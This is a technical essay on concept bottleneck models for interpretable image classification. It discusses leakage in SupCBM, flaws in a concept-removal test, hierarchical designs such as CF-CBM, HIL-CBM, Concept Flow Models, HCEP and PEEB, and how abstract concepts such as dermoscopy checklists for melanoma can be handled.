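Sun and colleagues claim that the design eliminates leakage from graded scores. They compare two classes, such as goldfish and betta. Shared concepts add the same amount to both classes' scores, so only concepts that belong to one of the two can separate them. The model therefore can't use a slight difference in the score for "orange body" to tell goldfish from bettas, as a learned label predictor could.

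Srivastava and colleagues prove that a learned weighted sum over random, meaningless concepts can reproduce any weighted sum of the image encoder's outputs, provided there are at least as many concepts as outputs. SupCBM's matrix has a real advantage here because its weights aren't learned, so a model can't recombine meaningless scores in this way.

The argument shows which concepts can affect the comparison, but not what their scores express. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a definition that makes the gap visible. It measures leakage as

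I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, ĉ the graded scores, c their yes/no versions, and H the remaining uncertainty. The result is what the graded scores still reveal about the label to someone who already knows every yes and no.

Suppose that in another photograph "fan tail" scores 0.58 and "veil tail" 0.62, while "round body" and "slender body" both score 0.6. As yes/no answers, all four are "yes" and the classes tie, but the graded scores favour the betta by 0.04. The label then depends on a gap that means nothing to a reader, as in the woodpecker example, and the matrix allows both tail concepts to count.

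The detector can also do what the label predictor no longer can. Ignore for a moment the step that turns the detector's outputs into probabilities, and write each output as w · z, where z is the list of numbers from the image encoder and w is a list of learned weights. The total for goldfish is then

w₁ · z + w₂ · z + … = (w₁ + w₂ + …) · z

The sum in brackets can equal any list of weights, including the one that best recognises goldfish by their bowls. If training rewards the detector for giving the correct class a high total, the detector can slightly raise its scores for "fan tail" and "round body" whenever the photograph looks like a goldfish overall. The concept labels counteract this to an extent that depends on the labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that training on class labels alone can leave concepts radically different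 from what their names mean.

Training the two stages in sequence is a common precaution, and *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a version trained this way. For SupCBM, sequential training would solve only part of the problem, because the concept labels contain the class.

### Concept labels that depend on the class

Sun and colleagues score a photograph only against the descriptions listed for its true class. If "fan tail" is listed only for goldfish, then only goldfish photographs can get that label, even if other fish have tails of exactly the same shape. The class is by far the easiest clue to these labels, so a detector that recognised goldfish by their colour or by the bowl would match them nearly as well as one that looked at the tail. It couldn't match them perfectly, because pooling gives "fan tail" to only some goldfish.

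Ruling out the descriptions of other classes prevents some of CLIP's absurd mistakes, such as labelling a truck with "fan tail". The restriction is also common. Srivastava and colleagues use their object detector to look only for the concepts of a photograph's own class, and Zhao and colleagues give a photograph a concept only if it belongs to the class and CLIP also finds a match.

De Santis and colleagues tested how restricting concept labels by class affects Srivastava and colleagues' model on CUB. With the restriction, the model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. It did equally well with random words in place of the concepts. They then had each concept labelled across all the photographs, regardless of species. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and the real ones were slightly more accurate when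 the model used few concepts per prediction.

Srivastava and colleagues train their detector before their label predictor, so the label predictor's errors don't affect the detector's training. The class information must have come from the concept labels. De Santis and colleagues didn't test SupCBM, whose labels vary more within a class, but any description unique to one class has the same weakness. This is a more serious problem for users than the small gaps between graded scores. Someone who sees "fan tail, 0.8" would take it as independent evidence for "goldfish", when the detector may have given that score because it recognised a goldfish.

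SupCBM could have scored every description against every photograph with little computation. For CUB, 6,000 descriptions and 5,990 training photographs make about 36 million pairs, and each pair needs only one comparison of two vectors that CLIP has already computed. Deciding which matches to accept would be harder, because keeping the two best descriptions per part only makes sense within a class. Scores for different descriptions aren't on the same scale, so each description might need its own cutoff, set using some human labels.

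CUB can also be used to test what a detector has learned. Saralajew and colleagues explain that the original annotations cover individual photographs and include a code for attributes that the worker couldn't see. A builder could take the photographs of cardinals in which the crown is visible and compare the "red crown" scores of the red males with those of the brown females. If the females score as high as the males, the detector has learned to recognise cardinals rather than red crowns. The original annotations contain many mistakes, so someone should recheck the few dozen photographs involved, which would take an afternoon.

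### Accuracy and what it can be credited to

Sun and colleagues compared SupCBM with four earlier CBMs and with a classifier without concepts that uses the image encoder's output directly. They consider this classifier an upper bound for a CBM. The table shows the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. It omits two CBMs that did worse than LaBo wherever they were tested.

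| Dataset | No concepts (raw features) | Label-free CBM | LaBo | SupCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.41 | 78.88 | 83.82 | 85.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 86.40 | 87.90 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 65.13 | 69.10 | 70.11 |
| HAM10000 | 84.07 | 72.79 | 82.03 | 83.28 |

SupCBM is the most accurate CBM on all four datasets. On CUB's 5,790 test photographs, it got about 125 more right than LaBo. It is about as accurate as the raw features, with a difference of about 25 photographs on CUB and one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it beat the raw features, which were supposed to be an upper bound. This is possible because SupCBM turns each concept's output into a probability before adding it up, so it can draw class boundaries that a weighted sum of the features can't.

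Sun and colleagues call these results highly encouraging. They show that using a vocabulary of parts and attributes needn't reduce accuracy much. Whether it improves accuracy is still unclear, because SupCBM differs from LaBo in its concept labels and label predictor as well as its concepts.

The paper's other experiments suggest that the training explains SupCBM's higher accuracy. In one, Sun and colleagues gave SupCBM's concepts to a simpler model that maps CLIP's similarity scores directly onto the classes. SupCBM was more accurate with all three image encoders they tried. Both models had the same vocabulary, so the vocabulary can't explain the difference. The paper doesn't include the reverse experiment, training SupCBM the same way on a list that includes words like "animal" and "courage". De Santis and colleagues' result with random words suggests that accuracy might hardly change.

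Later models have also matched SupCBM's accuracy without its two prompts. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their model with SupCBM, and their set-up differs somewhat, so the fairest approach is to compare each model's lead over the raw features in its own paper.

| Dataset | SupCBM's lead | Zhao and colleagues' lead |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

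These are percentage points, and for each dataset the two papers used the same type of CLIP encoder. Zhao and colleagues also use mostly visible features as concepts, but they generate them with a single prompt that includes photographs and combine them in a learned weighted sum. Their concept labels also depend on the class, so their lead isn't clear evidence of better concepts either.

SupCBM's accuracy doesn't show whether people can check its explanations, and Sun and colleagues ran no study with people. The explanations for the albatross and petunia photographs look sensible, but Sun and colleagues chose those photographs themselves. Nobody has measured how often viewers would agree that the wing is narrow, or whether a person who corrects "narrow" usually gets the right species.

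### The concept-removal test

Sun and colleagues wrote that the field had no quantitative measure of leakage, so they designed one. They train a model with all its concepts, rank the concepts by importance, and then remove them at inference time, starting with the most important. They reason that if a model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall quickly. A leaky model should lose accuracy more slowly, because information about the label is spread over many concept scores that have little to do with the concepts' names.

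They ran the test on CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. To keep the comparison fair, every model with real concepts used SupCBM's vocabulary. They also tested a dummy model with random concepts, which could use only leaked information. After losing its top 10% of concepts, the dummy model still had an accuracy of about 20% on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on the flowers. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest on both datasets. When a learned label predictor replaced SupCBM's fixed matrix, accuracy fell more slowly than SupCBM's but reached chance level sooner than LaBo's.

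The dummy model's result shows that a model whose concepts mean nothing can be very accurate and can stay accurate after losing many of them. But it doesn't follow, as the reasoning assumes, that a fast fall in accuracy indicates little leakage. Three invented models that tell goldfish from bettas, each right 95% of the time, show why.

| Model | What its scores reflect | Accuracy without the tail concepts |
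|---|---|---|
| A | The shape of the tail, correctly detected | 50% |
| B | The tail, body, fins and mouth, all correctly detected | 93% |
| C | The whole fish and its bowl, under the name "fan tail" | 50% |

Models A and B don't leak, but B holds up after the removal because it has other good evidence. A test that rewards a fast fall would rank B below C, whose only important concept is mislabelled. The test mainly measures how much a model relies on a few concepts.

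SupCBM's matrix forces that concentration. On CIFAR-100, the vocabulary has up to 3,000 descriptions, and each class can draw on only 30 of them. Removing those 30 (1% of the list) reduces the class's total to zero. In a model with learned weights, a class may also use all the other descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy reaches its minimum once all the concepts that contribute to its decisions are removed, so changing the number of contributing concepts can change the test result. They propose comparing models only when they use the same number of concepts per decision. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the decision.

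The version of SupCBM with learned weights is a better comparison with LaBo, since neither has the fixed matrix. Sun and colleagues attribute its faster fall to training the detector with class labels, which they say keeps irrelevant concepts out. They may be right, but a detector that had simply learned the classes would produce the same fall. De Santis and colleagues' model with random words as concepts needed only one or two of them per prediction. Removing those would have ruined the prediction at once, which under this test would have indicated very little leakage.

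## Choosing among other kinds of concept hierarchy

SupCBM arranges its concepts by part, so "fan tail" belongs under "tail". Other models that researchers call hierarchical relate their levels in different ways. In some, the upper level covers the whole image and the lower level one region of it. In others, the levels are broad and narrow classes, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", or earlier and later steps in a decision.

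These relations give a user different things to check. A user who knows which region of the photograph a word refers to can look there, but knowing that a Tibetan mastiff is a dog tells them only about the classes, not about the photograph. A mistake at the upper level spoils everything below it in some models and changes nothing in others.

### The whole image and its patches

A model that compares phrases with a whole photograph can activate concepts for details that aren't visible. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) give the example of a model that recognises an elephant and then activates "tusks", even if the tusks are out of sight. To find more local evidence, their model, CF-CBM, divides each photograph into a grid of 16 patches. It compares the upper-level concepts with the whole image and the lower-level attributes with each patch.

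The upper-level concepts are the names of the classes. For CUB, these are the 200 species names, and the lower-level concepts are the dataset's 312 attributes. Every name and attribute has an on/off switch, which the model sets separately for each image or patch. The model uses an attribute only if its switch is on and the switch for at least one species with that attribute is also on. Each level learns to predict the species, and a further training term pushes the switches towards "off" to keep explanations short.

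On CUB, the upper level was 79.5% accurate and the lower level 73.2%. Without the link between them, the lower level's accuracy fell to 59.6%. Panousis and colleagues attribute the gain to context passed down from the whole image. But the upper concepts are species names, so that context includes the model's estimate of the species. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model became better at detecting attributes in patches.

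They also compared the attributes the model switched on with CUB's annotations, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes both sources mark as present divided by the number that at least one marks. The index was 32.5% against the species labels and 17.6% against the labels for individual photographs. An earlier model without the hierarchy scored 17.2% and 9.5%, so the hierarchy helped. Still, the attributes matched what is typical of a species better than what workers reported for the photograph, although mistakes in the workers' labels must account for some of the difference.

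Dividing an image into patches doesn't help when an attribute can't be seen. For the Sussex spaniel, an ImageNet class, the attributes that CF-CBM borrowed from other breeds included "devoted to its family" and a lifespan of 11 to 15 years. Patch boundaries also don't follow anatomy, so a patch may contain half a beak and some sky. And because a class's score comes from the single patch that supports it most, it can't combine evidence from a crest in one patch and a tail in another.

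If the upper level wrongly switches off the correct species, the model loses every attribute of that species that no active species shares. If it wrongly switches on another species, the model may use attributes that the bird lacks. On CUB, about half of the species names, or roughly 100, were on for an average photograph. The model therefore probably loses few correct attributes, but a list that long is useless as an explanation.

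### General and specific classes

HIL-CBM, the model in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, gives each photograph two labels, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", and explains each label with its own concepts. The concepts for "dog" might include fur and four legs, while those for the breed can be more specific, such as coat colour.

HIL-CBM aims for general labels near the basic level, the one people usually name first. It leaves out "animal" because the typical properties of animals, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to ground in an image. It also leaves out "canine" because terms from biological taxonomy can be unfamiliar or too close in meaning to the terms at neighboring levels. GPT-4's grouping produced 61 such categories for ImageNet and 70 for CUB.

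The model has a separate concept layer for each level, and both layers are trained to match CLIP's scores, as in the label-free CBM. A visual consistency loss encourages the two layers to use the same region of the photograph. It penalises the squared difference between two heat maps, one for each layer, made with Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions most affect a network's output. Each map combines all of its layer's concepts, so the loss doesn't connect "fur" at the higher level with "black and white fur" at the lower level. The loss can also be low when both layers rely on the same irrelevant region, such as a patch of grass.

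Each layer then gets a label predictor with most of its weights at zero. After training the predictors separately, the developers train them together with the loss

L = L(general) + L(specific) + 0.1 · L(path)

The first two terms penalise wrong labels at each level. The third, a semantic consistency loss, rewards the model for giving high probability to the correct pair, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff".

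HIL-CBM has more concepts than a model with one level, and this alone could explain a higher accuracy. To test this, its developers enlarged the label-free CBM's flat vocabulary to match HIL-CBM's total number of concepts. The table shows accuracy on the specific classes, in percent.

| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 74.31 | 71.95 |
| Label-free CBM with the enlarged vocabulary | 74.39 | 72.09 |
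| HIL-CBM without joint training or consistency losses | 73.90 | 72.03 |
| HIL-CBM | 75.35 | 75.54 |

The extra concepts made almost no difference, and the developers conclude that the gain comes from the hierarchy. The third row suggests a narrower conclusion, because a two-level model without the additional training was no better than the flat one. The joint stage also retrains the remaining weights without the penalty that had kept them small. This might improve a flat model too, but the flat model in the comparison had no such stage.

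The two predictors run in parallel, so a mistake in the general label doesn't affect the specific one. But the labels can contradict each other, for example by calling a photograph both "cat" and "golden retriever". The specific label belonged to the predicted general category for 89.6% of CUB photographs and 84.4% of ImageNet photographs. When the labels conflict, a user can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the concepts.

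On ImageNet, the specific label fell into the correct general category for 87.8% of photographs, while the general predictor was correct for 81.5%. Forcing the specific label to agree with the general one when they conflict could therefore make the model worse, even though the general label seems easier to get right. The developers suggest having a person correct the general label, after which the model considers only the specific classes within it. They illustrate this with an example but consider the benefit too hard to measure fairly.

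In a user study, 50 people recruited online rated explanations for 35 ImageNet photographs on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Label-free CBM | HIL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the explanation help you understand the classification? | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| How far do you agree that the explanation is accurate? | 2.84 | 3.38 |

The share of helpfulness ratings at 1 or 2 fell from 41% to 22%. People clearly preferred HIL-CBM's explanations, but such ratings don't measure whether anyone caught an error. The helpfulness question asked why the model had chosen the true class, which gave raters no reason to doubt the label. HIL-CBM also explains two labels instead of one, and people may prefer a fuller explanation whether or not it is correct.

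### Steps on the way to a class

HIL-CBM predicts its two labels independently. The model in Wang and Paschke's *Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead works through a tree of choices, each with its own concepts. For a photograph of a cat, it uses "facial markings" and "fur texture" to choose "animal" over "vehicle". It then uses "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to rule out frogs, birds and deer, and finer details of the whiskers to separate the cat from dogs and horses. "Animal" is the name of a branch, so the user doesn't have to accept it as evidence for "cat". But the photograph comes from CIFAR-10, so a viewer could hardly make out whisker pads.

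To build the tree, Wang and Paschke average CLIP's image vectors for each class and repeatedly merge the closest groups. They remove branching points that separate their classes poorly, then use a language model to name the groups. A language model also generates candidate concepts, and a statistical procedure selects a small set of these for each branching point.

The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction for each class:

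P(cat) = P(animal) × P(domesticated, given animal) × P(cat, given domesticated)

Training raises this product for the correct class but doesn't reward each step separately. When Wang and Paschke added a reward for each step, accuracy fell slightly.

Suppose the model is shown a cat but gives "animal" a probability of 0.45 and "vehicle" 0.55 at the first step. If the two later steps towards "cat" each have a probability of 0.9, the total for "cat" is 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.36. If the most likely vehicle is a car, with a probability of 0.5 within its branch, its total is about 0.28. The model still outputs "cat" because it compares complete paths instead of choosing a branch at the first step. But if "animal" had a probability of only 0.2, the total for "cat" could not exceed 0.2, however strong the evidence of whiskers, and the model would output "car" with a total of 0.4. A user could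 then trace the mistake to the first step and check the few concepts used there.

With 60 concepts in total on CIFAR-10, the tree was 91.6% accurate and used an average of about 7 concepts per class, while LaBo was 90.9% accurate and used about 58. On CUB, with a budget of 400 concepts, the tree was 65.7% accurate and LaBo 65.1%. The tree again used far fewer concepts, 109 against 358, but 109 is still more than a person is likely to check.

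Wang and Paschke also replaced the concepts with random words. On CIFAR-10, a flat model was then 89.2% accurate and the tree 76.5%, so the tree made it harder to exploit meaningless concepts. It didn't prevent this, though, since the tree was still 62.0% accurate on CIFAR-100 with random words, compared with 72.3% with real concepts.

Deeper trees break a decision into smaller steps, but they were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same. Each branching point then has fewer concepts, and errors accumulate along the path. For the main comparisons, Wang and Paschke cut every tree down to four branching points.

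The names of the branches can mislead users even when the model takes the right path. For a belted kingfisher, the path goes through "Songbirds & Passerines", although kingfishers are neither. The language model presumably chose a name that fitted most of the group. The concepts on the path included "orange streaks", which Wang and Paschke acknowledge were not in the photograph, and "vocal sac", an inflatable throat pouch that kingfishers don't have. A tree can show at which step a concept entered the decision, but the concept may not describe the bird.

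### Directions in CLIP's vector space

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) introduces HCEP, a method that includes broader categories in the explanation itself. For example, it explains a photograph of a cat with the path from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". The method is meant to prevent inconsistent explanations, such as one that includes both "animal" and "vehicle".

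HCEP represents the hierarchy geometrically. Each class has a vector, the average of CLIP's vectors for its training images, and each broader category has the average of its children's vectors. The method then subtracts each parent's vector from its child's. What remains should represent whatever distinguishes the child from its parent. Adding these differences along a path leads back to the class:

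cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Without the subtraction, the shortest explanation for a photograph of a cat would be the vector for "cat" alone.

For a new photograph, HCEP searches for a path whose vectors, each multiplied by some number, add up as closely as possible to the photograph's vector. It starts at the top and searches only the children of the category it has reached. The vectors stay fixed, and only the final label predictor, which computes the class from the multipliers, needs training.

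The search works best if the vectors for a category's descendants lie close to its own vector and away from its siblings' vectors. The step from parent to child should also be at right angles to the parent's vector, so that adding detail doesn't alter the broader meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for ImageNet roughly satisfy both conditions.

A wrong choice at the top of the hierarchy would normally make every later category wrong. HCEP reduces this risk by keeping several partial paths and dropping those that leave the most of the photograph's vector unexplained. If "object" seems to fit slightly better than "animal" at first, the search can still choose the animal path once it reaches "cat". Increasing the number of paths from 1 to 32 made the recovered categories more accurate and added little computing time.

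On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, HCEP recovered the correct categories more reliably than the other interpretable methods in the comparison and classified images about as accurately. When each ImageNet class had only a few training images, HCEP classified images the most accurately of these methods. However, it relies on a good hierarchy. WordNet provides one for ImageNet, but Nguyen and colleagues had a language model build the one for CIFAR-100, and they warn that it may contain inconsistencies.

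"Correct" here means that the categories lie on a valid path to the photograph's true class. The path "animal, mammal, cat" therefore counts as fully correct for any photograph of a cat, although it consists of two superordinate categories and the class itself. The differences between categories might be more useful to a viewer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear" minus "bear" could mean "white fur", which a person can outline. But photographs of polar bears also tend to contain snow and ice, and subtracting averages would keep that difference too. Someone would have to test what each vector responds to before naming it.

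### Descriptions matched to parts of the bird

SupCBM names a part but compares the part's description with the whole photograph. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first locates 12 parts of a bird, including the throat and the wings, and draws a box around each. It then compares each part with descriptions that GPT-4 wrote of that part for every species, so the throat in the photograph is compared with each species' throat description.

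The score for species y is the sum of the 12 matches:

score(y) = Σ vᵢ · tᵢ(y)

Here vᵢ is the vector for part i in the photograph, and tᵢ(y) is the vector for the description of that part in species y. Someone who doubts the description "rusty throat" can see which region the model used and check its colour.

Training begins with about 295,000 photographs of nearly 11,000 bird species. The model first learns to match parts with descriptions while an existing object detector locates the parts. It then learns to locate them itself by imitating the detector. After further training on CUB, it was 88.8% accurate. The initial photographs contributed much of this accuracy, since one version of the model reached 86.7% with them and 77.8% without them.

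Pham and colleagues tested whether the descriptions matter by swapping them between species. The swap reduced PEEB's accuracy, measured before the further training on CUB, from 64.3% to 0.9%, close to chance for 200 species. An earlier CLIP classifier that also included the species' names in its text fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%, so its descriptions contributed almost nothing.

The swap shows that PEEB's labels depend on the text, but it doesn't show that the text is true. Pham and colleagues checked 20 species and found that, on average, 45% of GPT-4's descriptions were inaccurate. A false description can still help the model, because training pairs it with photographs of the species. If GPT-4 wrongly gives a white-throated bird a yellow throat, the model can learn to match that wording with a white throat. Swapping the descriptions would then reduce accuracy just as it would if they were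 true.

Species the model has never seen are a better test, since it can't have learned their descriptions as codes for the species. In one such experiment, PEEB correctly classified 41.7% of photographs of unseen species and 80.8% of photographs of species it had trained on. What it learned about the words evidently applies to new birds to some extent, but much of its accuracy on familiar species may come from learning which wording goes with which bird.

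Users can also add a species by writing its description. Pham and colleagues gave PEEB a photograph of an eastern bluebird, which isn't one of CUB's species, and PEEB classified it as an indigo bunting, another blue bird. They copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, changed those for the throat and wings to match a birdwatching guide, and added the result as a new class. PEEB then classified the photograph as an eastern bluebird. Unlike an intervention, this kind of edit applies to every later photograph.

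In PEEB, a mistake at the upper level is a misplaced box, which makes the model compare a description of the throat with, say, the belly. The user can see that the box is misplaced, and the other 11 parts still count. Hidden parts are harder, because the model scores them anyway. Pham and colleagues suggest training it to output zero for them.

### Matching the hierarchy to the task

The best choice depends on what the intended users already know and what they can look for in the image.

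| Model | Upper level | Lower level | If the upper level is wrong | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-CBM | Class names for the whole image | Attributes in patches | True attributes may disappear and false ones may enter | Images with small, local details but no fixed set of parts |
| HIL-CBM | General class | Specific class | The specific label stays the same but may conflict with the general one | Many specific classes within familiar general ones |
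| Concept Flow Models | Early choices between groups | Later choices between similar classes | Every class on the correct branch loses probability | Classes that fall into clear groups, where users want to find the step that failed |
| HCEP | Broad category | Narrower category within it | The rest of the path is wrong unless the search has kept the correct one | Tasks with an established taxonomy and few training images |
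| PEEB | Part and its location | Description of that part for each class | The model compares the description with the wrong region | Classes that share the same visible parts, such as birds or dogs |

For identifying birds, PEEB's design gives users the most to check, provided someone corrects its part descriptions first. With 200 species and 12 parts, this means comparing 2,400 descriptions with a field guide. The design wouldn't work for a dataset of rooms and landscapes, because a library and a beach have no parts in common.

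A builder can also combine these relations. For example, a bird classifier could give the general label "woodpecker" and the evidence for it, as HIL-CBM would, and then show boxes around the parts that identify the species. A beginner could check the general label, while an experienced birdwatcher could skip to the boxes.

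## Handling abstract concepts that a task cannot do without

PEEB can describe a bird's throat because every bird has one, but a painting's mood isn't in any one part of the canvas. Similarly, people often judge an email's urgency or a mole's malignancy from the whole without being able to say why. A classifier can predict all three as labels if people label the training examples. Using one of these concepts as evidence for another label causes a problem, because a user then has to decide whether the concept's score is right.

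The three also differ in what would settle a disagreement. A laboratory can examine a mole after a doctor removes it. If someone ignores an email whose urgency is disputed, the consequences may show who was right. For a painting's mood, the only evidence is other viewers' opinions.

### General categories built from shared features

Abstract words for general categories are easier to handle than words for non-physical concepts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a label-free CBM to form four basic-level categories from features shared by twelve ImageNet subclasses (*Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?*). They report high accuracy but give no figure in their one-page abstract. A builder who wants "dog" in an explanation can therefore compute it from visible features that dogs share, which might be a muzzle, fur and a tail.

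A model that only has to separate four categories could be accurate by relying on a few convenient differences, whether or not the subclasses share them. Xie and colleagues ran generalisation and ablation experiments to test whether the model had learned more than a mapping from images to labels, but they give no numbers for these experiments either.

Even if the result holds, it covers only categories whose members look alike. Spaniels and terriers share many visible features, but Rosch and colleagues' participants listed far fewer common attributes for furniture, so the method should work less well there. Examples of a non-physical concept may share no visible features. A firefighter on a ladder and a patient waiting for surgery can both show courage, but photographs of them may have nothing else in common.

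### How much the images of an abstract word vary

Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, measured this variation. They chose about 500 very concrete nouns, such as "banana", and 500 very abstract ones, such as "accountability", and collected 25 images from Bing and up to 500 from Flickr for each noun. For each image, they found the most similar images in the whole collection and counted how many belonged to the same noun.

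| Images | Neighbours compared | Same noun, abstract | Same noun, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 25 per noun | 25 | 2.83% | 26.44% |
| Flickr, 25 per noun | 25 | 3.71% | 6.67% |
| Flickr, up to 500 per noun | 500 | 2.27% | 6.63% |

For a concrete noun on Bing, six or seven of the 25 most similar images were of the same noun on average, compared with fewer than one for an abstract noun. Images picked at random would match about 0.1% of the time, so even abstract nouns have some visual regularity. The gap is much smaller on Flickr, where people tag their own photographs loosely. The network that measured similarity had learned from photographs of objects, which presumably favours the concrete nouns. When Tater and colleagues compared only colours, abstract nouns did slightly better on the smaller Flickr set, with 1.70% of the most similar images matching, against 0.95% for concrete nouns.

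Researchers have found five common reasons why images of the same word differ. The word may have several meanings, the object may appear in different surroundings, people may picture the idea differently, or the word may also be a film title. The fifth reason is that some words, such as "intention", have no distinctive look, and their images often just show the written word. A concept detector trained on those images could learn to detect lettering.

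People also have trouble going from the image back to the word. One picture for "equality" shows six colourful hands, and when Tater and colleagues asked 39 people what it depicted, 27 gave words for the colours. Someone who sees a high score for "equality" on that picture can confirm that it shows hands in several colours, but not that the hands stand for equality.

*Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2023) surveys systems for recognising such concepts and reports macro F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.25. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the classes, and a perfect score is 1. The highest-scoring system was trained on a million images and the news articles around them. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti computed its 0.25 themselves from a list of words that includes "Tuesday"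 as well as "justice", so the score only partly measures recognition of abstract concepts.

The newest of these systems dates from 2022, and current models may score much higher. But a higher score would only mean that a model matches the annotators' labels more often, which doesn't help a user who disagrees with the annotators about which advertisements express "freedom".

Some high-level words are less difficult. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti separate actions and events, on which viewers mostly agree, from emotions, overall aesthetic judgements, and symbols and values. Words for actions and events, such as "running" and "parade", can go through the ordinary outlining and agreement tests.

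### Dropping the concept

The simplest option is to leave the abstract concept out and see how much accuracy falls. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, for example, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) predicted the labels "Young", "Attractive" and "Male" for photographs of celebrities from visible concepts such as blond hair and heavy makeup. A standard CBM was 84.0% accurate and their own model 83.0%, compared with 84.7% for a network with no concepts.

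Visible features evidently predicted these labels almost as well as the whole image did. But none of the models had an abstract concept, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing one. The average over three labels may also hide a larger loss on "Attractive". A model that reproduces that label has learned the taste of whoever labelled the photographs, even if every concept it uses is easy to see.

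A builder can measure the effect of dropping an abstract concept by training the same model with and without it. If accuracy stays the same, the remaining concepts may cover the abstract one, or their scores may be leaking the same information. Using a hard CBM for both versions rules out at least the leakage through graded scores.

### Replacing the concept with visible signs

Dermatologists have long broken an abstract judgement into signs. One of their methods for examining moles with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, is a seven-point checklist, which Kato, Horimoto and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers*. Three major signs count for 2 points each and four minor signs for 1 point each. A mole that scores 3 or more is suspicious enough to remove.

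Like a CBM's label predictor, the checklist is a weighted sum of named concepts with a cutoff. A mole with an atypical pigment network and irregular dots scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the doctor removes it. If a colleague thinks the dots are regular, the score drops to 2 and the decision changes. Both doctors know they disagree about the dots, which they might not if they had only said "malignant" and "benign".

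They will often disagree, though. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists look for such signs in 200 images, about half of which showed melanomas. The table gives a multi-rater version of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Sign | Points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network (an uneven grid of pigmented lines) | 2 | 0.42 |
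| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 0.35 |
| Atypical vessels | 2 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 0.45 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 0.38 |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | 0.37 |
| Regression structures (white or blue areas) | 1 | 0.47 |

Five of the seven signs include the word "atypical" or "irregular", so the checklist replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. A pigment network is atypical if its lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing, but the definition doesn't say how much they must vary. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) acknowledges that such definitions leave "much room for interpretation". Agreement was only slightly higher for simpler properties, with a kappa of 0.46 for having three or more colours and 0.49 for an asymmetric structure. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues don't report how often the five raters agreed on the diagnosis,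 so we can't tell whether raters agree more on the signs than on the judgement the signs replace.

The builder also has to decide what the total means. Kato and colleagues treat 3 points as a reason to remove the mole, while *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* counts 3 points as melanoma and anything less as a harmless mole. Only the first reading allows for many false alarms.

A higher cutoff misses more melanomas but flags fewer harmless moles. *Melanoma Biomarkers and Their Potential Application for In Vivo Diagnostic Imaging Modalities* gives figures for a simpler list of five signs, used without a dermatoscope: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter above 6 millimetres, and change over time. Requiring two of these signs caught 89% of melanomas and correctly cleared 65% of harmless moles. Requiring three caught 66% and cleared 80%. An image classifier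 working from a single photograph can't assess change, and it can't measure diameter unless the photograph includes a scale.

Some melanomas have none of the listed signs. Doctors derived most of these signs from one common type, and Kato and colleagues note that nodular melanomas often lack them. Other melanomas have almost no pigment, and unusual blood vessels are often the only clue. These vessels score 2 points on the checklist, one short of the cutoff.

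Adding signs can close such gaps, but annotators have to agree on each new sign too. A mixture of blue and black helps identify nodular melanomas, yet the five dermatologists' kappa for blue-black pigmentation was only 0.18.

For other signs, one image may never be enough. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 206 melanomas, some of which doctors had found by photographing moles repeatedly. Of the melanomas found this way, 59.2% had none of the conventional signs, and doctors noticed them only by comparing images side by side. Doctors mainly monitor moles that look unclear at first, so the share would be lower among melanomas in general.

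Few abstract concepts come with a checklist, so a builder may ask a language model to write one. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, give a reason for caution. They asked 21 language models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns and sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensory experience, emotion and word association. The models gave more word associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. Across the nouns, the models' mix of answers correlated with people's at no more than 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

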